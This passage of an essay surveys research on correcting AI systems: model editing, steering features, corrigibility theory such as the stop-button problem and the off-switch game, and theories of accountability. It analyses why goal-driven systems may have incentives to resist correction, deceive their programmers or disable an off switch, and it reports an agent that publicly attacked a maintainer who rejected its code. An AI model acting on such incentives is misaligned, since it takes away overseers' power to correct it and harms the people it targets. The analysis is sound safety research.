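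In 2020, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues applied this approach to a network that looked for signs of disease in images of plants. The network had been relying partly on the background. Experts marked the background as irrelevant, and after retraining, the network relied more on the leaves.

However, the penalty only covers what the user has marked. If the bank's program also receives telephone numbers, it can learn to use the area code in place of the postcode. The penalty would fall to zero and the postcode would disappear from the explanations, but the same applicants would still be refused. The bank has to check what happens to those applicants to find out whether the repair worked.

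### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

Large language models don't come with a list of concepts to edit, so researchers have tried to find the parts responsible for particular outputs, hoping this would show them which parts to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it does, using facts that a model had learned, such as the city where a landmark stands.

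A language model processes text in a series of layers. Hase and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find the layers that carry a fact. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they add random noise to the model's representation of the name "Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again, copying in the original activity from a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carried.

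The researchers then edited GPT-J to replace true facts with false ones, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They used 652 facts that the model had completed correctly, and edited one layer at a time. If the location of a fact shows where to edit it, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, which the inventors of the editing method had chosen with the help of causal tracing, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

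Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer tested, since edits worked almost perfectly at every other layer. That left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods. Success varied more in those tests, but tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

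An edit in one layer of a model may override information that the model has built up in other layers, just as a plumber can stop a leak in the kitchen by closing a valve in the cellar. Knowing where an error arises may therefore not show which layers could be edited to correct it.

Causal tracing was of some use for editing because it drew attention to the last word of the subject's name, where edits work better on average than at other words. The experiments covered only short factual statements and two models that are small by today's standards. Hase and colleagues themselves think research into how models work will probably improve editing at some point.

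Conversely, a successful repair does not show that the developer diagnosed the error correctly. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. In its main example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

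### Features that detect and features that steer

More recent work often uses sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. To steer the model, they increase a feature's activity while the model writes, hoping it will write more about the concept on the label.

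Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the labels are a poor guide to what happens when a feature is increased. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but increasing it a little had no visible effect, and increasing it a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly. Another feature did not respond to words about hair, but increasing it by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair. Few features are good at both detecting a concept and steering the model's output. In the two models they studied, detecting features were most common in the early layers and steering features in the late ones.

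Arad and colleagues therefore tested each feature by increasing it while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measuring whether the words associated with the feature became more likely. The test takes one short run per feature. They then discarded the features that had little effect.

One paper reports that selecting which of a model's internal features to steer with improved results two to three times on an established steering test. Its best scores at two layers were 0.55 and 0.47, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in an earlier study. But when the test was rerun without discarding any features, the scores were already 0.29 and 0.39, so selection accounts for less than a doubling at either layer. Telling the model in its instructions what to write about scored about 1.07. For an everyday correction, a clear instruction may be a better repair than anything based on the model's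 internal features.

In 2026, researchers were still working on how to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines the common practice of choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, these were not the best features for steering. One problem is that an autoencoder can split a concept between several similar features, so choosing only the most correlated ones can leave out others that steer about as well.

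Finding the cause of an error inside a model can still help repair it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had begun to give malicious answers on many subjects after training on bad answers in a narrow area, such as insecure code. They identified the features whose activity had risen most, then adjusted those features to see how the models' answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made a model without the bad training give malicious answers, and reducing it made the affected models give fewer.

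Correlation gave the researchers a list of candidate features, but they needed the intervention to find out which ones mattered. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the models' behaviour, and this repair did not depend on the feature. The feature may be more useful as a warning, because its activity can help predict whether a model will behave this way.

### What a useful diagnosis contains

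Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 decisions by its program and finds 100 wrong. A feature inside the program was active in 90 of the wrong decisions and 30 of the 900 right ones. When the feature was inactive, only 10 of 880 decisions were wrong, or about 1%. These figures do not show that switching the feature off would reduce the error rate to about 1%.

The bank can check by switching the feature off and running the same 1,000 applications again. If the feature only detects difficult applications, the program may still get 100 of them wrong. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference:

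P(wrong | feature off) ≈ 1%

P(wrong | do(feature off)) = 10%

A developer who wants to repair the program needs the figure on the second line, which shows what happens when someone turns the feature off. The first line covers only cases in which the feature happened to be off. The feature would still be good for flagging errors, since a clerk who reviewed the 120 applications that activated it would find 90 of the 100 errors. The same diagnosis can therefore be very useful for overruling outputs even when it is useless for altering the program.

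The bank also needs to know what else a change would do. Hase and colleagues measured this for their edits. After an edit that moves Paris to Italy, the model should give the new answer to reworded questions but still place Marseille in France. A useful diagnosis of the loan program might be, "If we remove the postcode and the area code, the program will accept most of these 100 applicants and decide the other 900 cases as before." The bank can test that claim on a copy of the program, whereas "The program is biased by location" does not specify what to change or what to expect afterwards. Powell's guess about Asimov's mining robot was similarly useful because he could test it with one shot.

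Old records are sometimes enough to test a proposed repair. Herrmann describes a program that warns the operator of an industrial plant to replace a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. The operator suspects that the program is too sensitive and considers raising the threshold for a warning. She can first look up cases in which the program correctly warned of a failure and check whether it would still have done so with the higher threshold. She needs to know what the threshold does, but not how the program arrived at it.

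Testing a repaired program on old cases can't show how it will handle new kinds of situations. Kulesza and colleagues gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo feature, partly because users can make a program worse while trying to correct it. A bank can likewise keep the old version of its program and compare the two versions' decisions on new applications before relying on the repair.

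## Whether a system that can explain itself has reason to accept correction

A developer can remove the postcode from a loan program without the program's cooperation, because the program has no plans that the change could disrupt. HAL, which had plans, explained itself frankly to Bowman while refusing correction. In the theory of such systems, a system has reason to do something, even without a will or feelings, if doing it raises its expected score on the goal it pursues.

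### Corrigibility and fixed goals

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements. The system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

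By this definition, a system is not corrigible if it always stops when someone presses the stop button but lies about whether anyone needs to press it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) similarly describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

A system with a fixed goal may have reason to be disobedient and dishonest. Suppose a bank builds a system to maximise the number of loans it makes, then realises that it should have counted only loans that customers repay. If the bank changes the goal, the system will make fewer loans, which is worse by its current goal, so it has reason to prevent the change. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the system understands what the bank meant. The system then also has reason to let the bank believe that the goal is already right, even if it could explain the mistake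 accurately.

Soares and colleagues studied the stop button as a small version of this problem. An obvious idea is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the result depends on the size of the reward. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The system can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either attempt reduces the value of the finished task to 9. Its expected scores are as follows.

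| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for a button press is too small, the system has reason to prevent a press, and if it is too large, the system has reason to cause one. With a reward of 10, it leaves the button alone, but only because interfering would reduce the task's value to 9. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how fragile this balance is. If interfering made the task worth 10.1 instead, the system would again do better by making a press less likely.

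The programmers could also add a penalty for deception. Soares and colleagues object that the system would still have an incentive to influence its programmers in any way that the definition of deception did not cover. The loan program that switched from postcodes to area codes avoided its penalty in a similar way. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system without that incentive, but they had not found a way to do it.

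### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers one possible reason for a system to accept correction. In the game, the system's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. If she presses the off switch, she gives the system evidence that its plan was bad for her.

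Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. She knows which it is, and the system does not. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If the system waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The system gains 3 by waiting, which is the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

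People do make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

Waiting for the supervisor is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 4, only if her error rate e is below 0.3. At an error rate of 0.4, waiting is worth 3, so the system does better by acting alone. If an explanation of the proposed action cuts her error rate to 0.2, waiting is worth 5, and the system has reason to wait. It also has reason to provide the explanation, because doing so raises the best available result from 4 to 5. That depends on the system and the supervisor sharing a goal, which the bank and its lending system did not.

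If an explanation makes her so compliant that she approves every proposal, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the system gains nothing by asking her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Someone who gets 12% of decisions wrong when the stake is 10 would get 45% wrong when it is 1. If the system's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

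Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π′ measures how quickly her probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the system's best guess. The first term grows with the system's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second term is the loss from waiting if the switch went off at random.

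Even in this theory, the system should not always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. A designer also has to limit how uncertain the system is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a system with too much uncertainty keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. But some uncertainty is necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who first communicates her preferences to the robot, and finds that if she is not fully rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

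### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the supervisor knows everything that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared goal and the perfectly rational supervisor. In this version, the system still sometimes does best by not asking the supervisor.

In the main example, a user wants an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

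| Her computer | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code but cannot tell her which code it has. With version 1.0, she expects an average of −1 from saying yes, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she expects +2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

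Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking, and asks only about modern code. The legacy code yields 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which yields 5. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant acts without asking half the time because this lets the user infer the type of code when it does ask.

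If the assistant can tell her whether the code is legacy or modern, it can ask every time. She then approves legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever a system can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it defers every time.

Garber and colleagues show that a partial account can make the system defer less. The next table adapts their example, with the payoffs rescaled and one raised slightly to break a tie. The user has one of four computers, the assistant has one of three types of code, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

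| Her computer | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the assistant can't describe the code, it does best by always asking. The user then agrees only on computer 4, where every type works, so the average is 60/12, or 5. If the assistant ran code C without asking, the average would be 59/12.

Suppose the assistant can now attach one of two labels to its question. Two labels cannot distinguish three types of code, and the worst mistake is to confuse A with B. The assistant therefore uses one label for A and the other for B, and the user approves each where it works, which contributes 30 for each type. It runs code C without asking, which contributes −2 − 2 + 3 + 20 = 19. The average is 79/12, or about 6.6. If it still asked every time, C would have to share a label with A or B, and the average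 could not exceed 78/12. An assistant that always asked before it could explain itself slightly better now acts without asking in a third of cases.

With a third label, the assistant can ask about everything again, and the average rises to 83/12. In Garber and colleagues' general version of the example, adding a single label can make the share of cases in which the system asks arbitrarily small. The system can also ask less often when the user herself knows more. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the assistant always asks a user who knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, it asks about only one of two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

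In all these examples, the user is better off on average when the system asks less, so less deference does no harm if the payoffs are right. Garber and colleagues worry about cases where the payoffs leave out part of what people want. A supervisor who values her power to stop the system, perhaps because she suspects that its goal is slightly wrong, can lose some of that power when she receives a better but incomplete account. The theory does not establish how common such losses are, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples resemble real situations. They also assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game has one round and that both sides find the best policy.

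### Whether deference survives learning

In the off-switch game, the system defers because it is unsure. If it believes that an action is good with probability p, where p is above one half, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). It gains by waiting only if

e < 1 − p

The supervisor therefore has to be wrong less often than the system would be acting alone. At p = 0.7, she can be wrong almost 30% of the time. If the system studies her past decisions until p reaches 0.99, she has to be wrong less than 1% of the time, and few people are that reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise find that, in their model, the gain from waiting shrinks to zero as the uncertainty does. They also concede that a system with other sources of information about the goal may have reason to learn from those and stop deferring.

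Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system that expects to learn a great deal later may even have reason to resist being shut down now, because shutdown would prevent it from using what it learns. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it against the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The essay gives the example of a system that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour.

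Defenders of the approach reply that a system that has learned correctly is right to be confident. At p = 0.99, acting alone is worth 9.8, while waiting for a supervisor who errs 5% of the time is worth 9.4, so her corrections would do more harm than good. On this view, the danger is a system that has learned the wrong thing, for example because its designers initially gave no weight to the possibility that turned out to be true. Some add that complete certainty may be so far off that a system will stay uncertain, and therefore deferential, for as long as anyone needs it to be.

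The first reply is correct about the mathematics, but it does not help the supervisor much. She wants to be able to correct the system in case it has learned the wrong thing, and a wrongly confident system may look just like a rightly confident one. Either could clearly and sincerely explain to her why it should go ahead.

Carey shows how much damage an error can do even when the system loses none of its uncertainty. In his game, the system has the correct reward function 90% of the time. Otherwise the function contains a sign error that makes a large loss look like a large gain. In 5% of all cases, the faulty system takes an action that makes the human lose 50, whatever she advises. These cases lower the game's expected value by 2.5. Since she can gain at most 2 in the other 95%, the game has a negative expected value for her.

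Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the system decides for itself whether to follow it, because the faulty reward function makes shutting down look like a mistake. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey, the human can steer a correctly programmed system to a safe reward of 1 and shut down a faulty one for a reward of 0. The game is then worth 0.9 to her. This works only if the system cannot bypass the switch. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that the system has no reason to remove even if the rest of its program is wrong.

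A system may also remain uncertain after it has learned all it can. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses what a system can infer about someone's goal from a single action. Suppose a system thinks it equally likely that a guest likes only tea and that she likes tea and coffee equally, and she takes tea. Every guest who likes only tea would take tea, and so would half of those who like both, so the probability that she likes only tea rises to two thirds. This one choice cannot raise it further, even if she always chooses what she likes. The paper treats this as a limitation of learning from people's behaviour. The remaining doubt gives the system some reason to ask her about coffee, but it does not help with a mistake that the system does not suspect.

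### Deference and honesty as separate requirements

Another approach is to make deference a requirement of its own, so that it does not depend on doubt. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a separate safety layer to a system that maximises a goal, and proves that the layer works in a large set of simplified worlds without hostile forces. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a system five goals in order of priority: to defer to the human, to keep the off switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid irreversible effects and, last, to do its task. The system maximises a weighted total:

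α₁ × deference + α₂ × switch + α₃ × truth + α₄ × caution + α₅ × task

The weights differ by enough that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference or honesty. In the game with payoffs of +10 and −10, the weights 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions, if an irreversible action scores −1 for caution. The system scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. With a supervisor who errs 40% of the time, it would gain 1 point at its task by acting alone but lose 2 × 43 = 86 for deference, so it waits.

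Nayebi proves that such a system waits whatever each side knows and however often the human errs, so the surprising results of Garber and colleagues do not arise. But it would also wait for a supervisor who is wrong 80% of the time, although waiting is then worth 7 − 8 = −1. Nayebi shows that a system can be corrigible without benefiting people, and vice versa. To guarantee that people do not lose on average, he must assume that shutting down does no harm on average and that the supervisor stops the system whenever her information favours stopping it. Explanations matter to this second assumption. Cutting her error rate from 0.4 to 0.2 no longer affects whether the system waits, but it still raises the value of waiting from 3 to 5.

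The truthfulness goal does not require a system to disclose anything. A system scores +1 if every statement it makes is true and −1 otherwise, so it can get the full score by saying nothing. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that asks but never mentions the type of code is still truthful, and the average payoff is 1. Naming the code raises the average to 2, but the assistant's reason to name it comes from the task goal, which ranks last. If that goal is faulty, which is when the supervisor most needs a full account, the system may have reason to leave things out or to choose true statements that mislead her.

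The proof also assumes that the system's score for truthfulness depends on whether its statements match the facts. Developers would have to train a measure of this, and the tests of models' self-reports show how hard that is. Nayebi calculates how much the guarantee weakens when the system learns its goals imperfectly. With the weights above, an error of up to 0.1 in the learned total raises the upper limit on the probability of failure to about 93%. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this limit, as long as the error did not grow with them.

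Nayebi extends the guarantee to systems that act over many steps and create other systems. But he proves that if an attacker can modify a system arbitrarily, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible. It is still possible to check a fixed number of steps, so a supervisor could certify a system for a limited period and then examine it again.

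## What it takes to be accountable, and whether a machine can be

A lending system can defer to its supervisor, make only true statements and still refuse someone a loan she should have had. The bank can overrule the refusal and change the system so it doesn't repeat the error. But if the refusal stopped her from buying the house she wanted, she may also want somebody to explain the decision, listen to her objections and compensate her. The system could perhaps explain the decision, but it has no money to compensate her.

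### Information, debate and consequences

Accountability originally meant bookkeeping. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), cites a history that traces it to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to count what they owned. The relationship has since almost reversed, and citizens now expect accounts from their rulers.

For Bovens, accountability usually has three stages. The actor first tells a forum, such as a court or a parliament, what it did, and explains and justifies its conduct if something went wrong. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

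An explanation therefore completes only part of the first stage. Suppose the bank tells the applicant in a letter that the program refused her because of her income. The bank has not justified using income in this way, nobody has questioned the bank about it, and the bank faces no consequences if the reason is bad. Publishing the program's code would not be enough either, because no particular forum would have to examine it and the bank would not have to reply to anyone who did.

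Bovens writes of "consequences" because "sanctions" would leave out too much. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish an agency but can still be very effective in getting people redress. An audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Some forums can also block or amend a decision, which both holds the actor to account and corrects its output. Consequences do not have to follow every time, but they have to be possible, or the actor is only supplying information.

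In *Conceptualizing Accountability*, the political scientist Andreas Schedler (1999) divides accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the obligation of officials to say what they are doing and explain it. Enforcement is the capacity to impose sanctions on those who violate their duties. Forster's Committee of the Mending Apparatus gave answers, but nobody could punish it. A regulator that fines a bank without hearing its explanation has enforcement without answerability, and may punish a decision the bank could have justified.

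Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all three stages in Magna Carta. Clause 61 created a forum of 25 barons. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand immediate redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force. Kun argues that AI needs a further step, in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the system, because punishing past conduct is only a means of improving later conduct.

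In Kun's scheme, an update can also follow directly from a question or a discussion, before anyone imposes a sanction. He cites a project to develop a video surveillance system, whose staff worked on an ethics board's questions between meetings. Many auditing tools do less than this. Ojewale and colleagues sorted 435 of them into seven audit stages, but Kun points out that none of the stages explicitly covers debate with the audited party or changes to the system.

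### Answerable without being to blame

Moral philosophers use "answerability" for something more basic than any official procedure. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith, 2012) holds that a person is answerable for something if it makes sense to demand that she justify it. She is not answerable for her height, because it makes sense to ask her to explain it, perhaps by citing her genes, but not to justify it. She is answerable for her actions, and for most of her beliefs, her emotions and what she fails to notice, because these generally reflect what she judges important.

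When a simple loan program refuses an applicant, she can ask why and get a true explanation, but she has to ask the people who chose the program's rules for a justification.

A person can properly be asked to answer for a decision without being to blame for it. A bank manager who has to answer for refusing a loan deserves no blame if she can justify the refusal by showing that the applicant could never have repaid it. She also deserves no blame if she admits that the refusal was wrong but has a good excuse, such as a false record from a credit agency that she had no reason to doubt.

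Smith was replying to Shoemaker (2011). His article, also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, held that these are three kinds of responsibility. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they are assessments of a person's character, judgement and regard for others. One of Shoemaker's examples is the mother of a serial killer, who cannot stop caring about her son although she thinks him worthless. He believes that her caring reflects on who she is, but that she has no reasons to give for it. Smith replies that a mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel this way, so the shared history is a reason. She admits that she sees no rational way to settle such cases, but concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

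This disagreement affects what a machine would need to be responsible. For Shoemaker, an agent is answerable if it could in principle cite its reasons for doing one thing instead of another. A language model can easily write a sentence giving such reasons, but the experiments with hints show that the sentence may leave out what changed the answer. Smith's account requires the conduct to reflect the agent's own judgement of what counts as a reason. It is hard to say whether any process inside a language model amounts to such a judgement, and a fluent answer from the model cannot settle the question.

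### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because she can predict and control its behaviour. She can't predict or control it well enough if the machine changes its own rules as it works, like the checkers program that Wiener described. Matthias concluded that society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

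Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe several positions on who should be responsible for what a learning machine does. Some philosophers regard even a learning machine as a tool whose behaviour results from the decisions of its designers and users. Others propose that somebody should accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do for accidents. Others would hold the machine itself responsible, at least in some limited sense, but critics object that it is pointless to punish something that cannot suffer or bear guilt.

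Matthias's argument works best for individual outputs. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she can predict that it may bite someone, and she is to blame if it does. Similarly, a bank knows that its program will wrongly refuse some people. A responsibility gap is more plausible when nobody could have expected that kind of harm. Even then, the gap may be only in blame, and somebody may still owe the victim an answer.

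In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that the real gap is in vulnerability, because a person is vulnerable to the system that makes decisions about her but the system is not vulnerable to her. They consider missing knowledge and control a distraction, since people also lack full knowledge and control of what they do. The shoppers who could not tell why they had chosen a pair of stockings are an example.

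### Machines that answer and machines that help people answer

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, suggests designing some devices to recognise when people demand an answer and to respond. He worries that people lose their connection to the world if they cannot discover why the devices around them act as they do. In one example, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights have gone down, and it replies that she sleeps better when the night-time settings start at 19:00.

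Tigard distinguishes such answers from full technical explanations, which people often neither need nor want. If someone asks a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "Because I need to breathe while eating" is an accurate explanation, but "Sorry, I have a cold" is a better answer. Tigard claims only that the ability to give such answers may be worth building into some devices. He denies that these devices would be answerable in the full human sense and accepts that they could deceive people.

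The proposal seems sensible for lights. It is riskier where people have a serious complaint, because an apology from a machine may satisfy them without changing anything, much as the committee's admission calmed the public in Forster's story. Another of Tigard's examples is a music app that admits it recommended a record because the label paid for it. The company decides whether the app reveals this, so users can rely on the answer only if someone can hold the company to account.

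*Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (Hatherall, Vallor and colleagues, 2023) outlines a prototype program that holds a dialogue with people affected by an automated system. It is meant to bridge the gaps inside an organisation that prevent the staff responsible for the system from answering to those people. The program can pass a question to the right person and return the reply, but people still have the duty to answer.

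When Kun describes how a forum would hold an AI accountable, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI, although he sometimes writes as though it could question and sanction the AI itself. An AI can be accountable through a responsible party much as a restaurant kitchen can be subject to inspection while the owner pays any fine.

Updating a system does not replace sanctioning it. The threat of a sanction gives an actor a reason to behave well, while an update to a simple loan program works whether or not the program has reasons. If a system has goals of its own, the threat of an update might work as a sanction, but it would also give the system a reason to hide its mistakes.

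### When there is nobody to ask

Research on AI has long recognised four barriers to accountability. Responsibility spreads among the many people who contribute to a system. Those people can attribute harm to bugs or find a scapegoat, and companies can own a system while disclaiming liability for it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that more effort cannot always remove these barriers, because in some arrangements nobody is available to explain the conduct, submit to judgement and bear the consequences.

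They derived 20 conditions of this kind from 15 papers and from interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 with a technical background, seven with a legal one and seven with a mixed social and technical one. Two conditions came up only in the interviews. Some interviewees flatly asserted that certain actors cannot be sanctioned, and some practitioners didn't know about accountability standards or had no contact with them.

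Nguyen and colleagues then applied the 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run their own agents, and found that 17 were present. One of their sources was an incident report by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains an open-source project. He had rejected a code change that an OpenClaw agent proposed, and the agent responded by publicly attacking him. The agent used an invented human identity, and the person who ran it could not be identified, so Shambaugh had nobody to question about what it wrote.

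The study shows how several conditions can reinforce one another, but its main claim is weaker than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible while the arrangement persists, but they accept that changing it can make accountability possible. If a website required agents' operators to identify themselves to it, a victim like Shambaugh would have somebody to ask. The figure of 17 also rests on only three public sources about a single system.

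### Answering for limits set in advance

The theory of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed for autonomous weapons and other machines, sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

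A self-driving car can brake and give way perfectly and still fail at tracking, for example if it hurries home when the driver planned to get there safely. A car might also satisfy tracking but not tracing, if it does exactly what its driver wants but nobody involved understands it well enough to answer for an accident.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. In its example, the leader of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines meetings only when it is reasonable to do so, perhaps because the slot is taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision. The leader would never have approved of this pattern, but she couldn't have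 seen it from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues want the person overseeing an agent to set out its purposes, its permissions, the values it should weigh and the situations in which it must hand a decision back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she compares its record with these instructions and revises them. She may not think to write that students should have priority until she sees how many the agent has turned away.

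They argue that whoever sets these limits must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, naming it after legal offences that require neither intention nor negligence. Suppose a confidential manuscript leaks through an exchange that nobody could have foreseen. On Shoemaker's view, she is not answerable for the leak, because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that she had an opportunity earlier, when she could have taken precautions against leaks in general.

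Kiener's reply is persuasive because a person can answer for a harm without admitting guilt. If a patient dies of an allergy that no test could have found, the surgeon still owes the family an account of what happened. The research leader can likewise justify or excuse what her agent did, deny that it caused the harm, argue that the harm was outside her role, or apologise. The students are entitled to ask her for an answer even if no one can tell from the records why the agent declined their meetings.

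Who else must answer depends on what failed. If the supervisor was careless in setting the agent's limits or reading its records, she may be to blame as well as answerable. If she set reasonable limits and the agent did not follow them, the company that supplied it is also answerable. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, so Baum and colleagues expect too many people to be answerable rather than too few, which they regard as the easier problem. But the supervisor may still refer a student to the company, and the company may refer the student back to the supervisor.

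The guarantee also does not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense. Baum and colleagues leave open who must compensate the victim, and they warn that an organisation can write instructions and file inspection records without controlling anything. They conclude that an owner should wait to use a system that nobody can oversee properly. Their account of responsibility covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. It leaves out agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, and institutions in place of the single person, although many of the most powerful systems belong to institutions.

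### Whether people are owed an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a moral right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid, such as the welfare system. Vredenburgh argues that an institution owes people an explanation of the rules it uses to make decisions, and of why it considers those rules justified.

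Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, who applied for a job with the Red Cross in Arkansas and received a rejection that cited a criminal charge involving methamphetamine. The charge belonged to another Catherine Taylor with the same date of birth. The applicant could dispute the charge only because the rejection cited it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London objects to demands for explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it. Plausible theories have often led them to use treatments that did not work. London would rather have careful tests of a program's accuracy than an explanation of its diagnosis.

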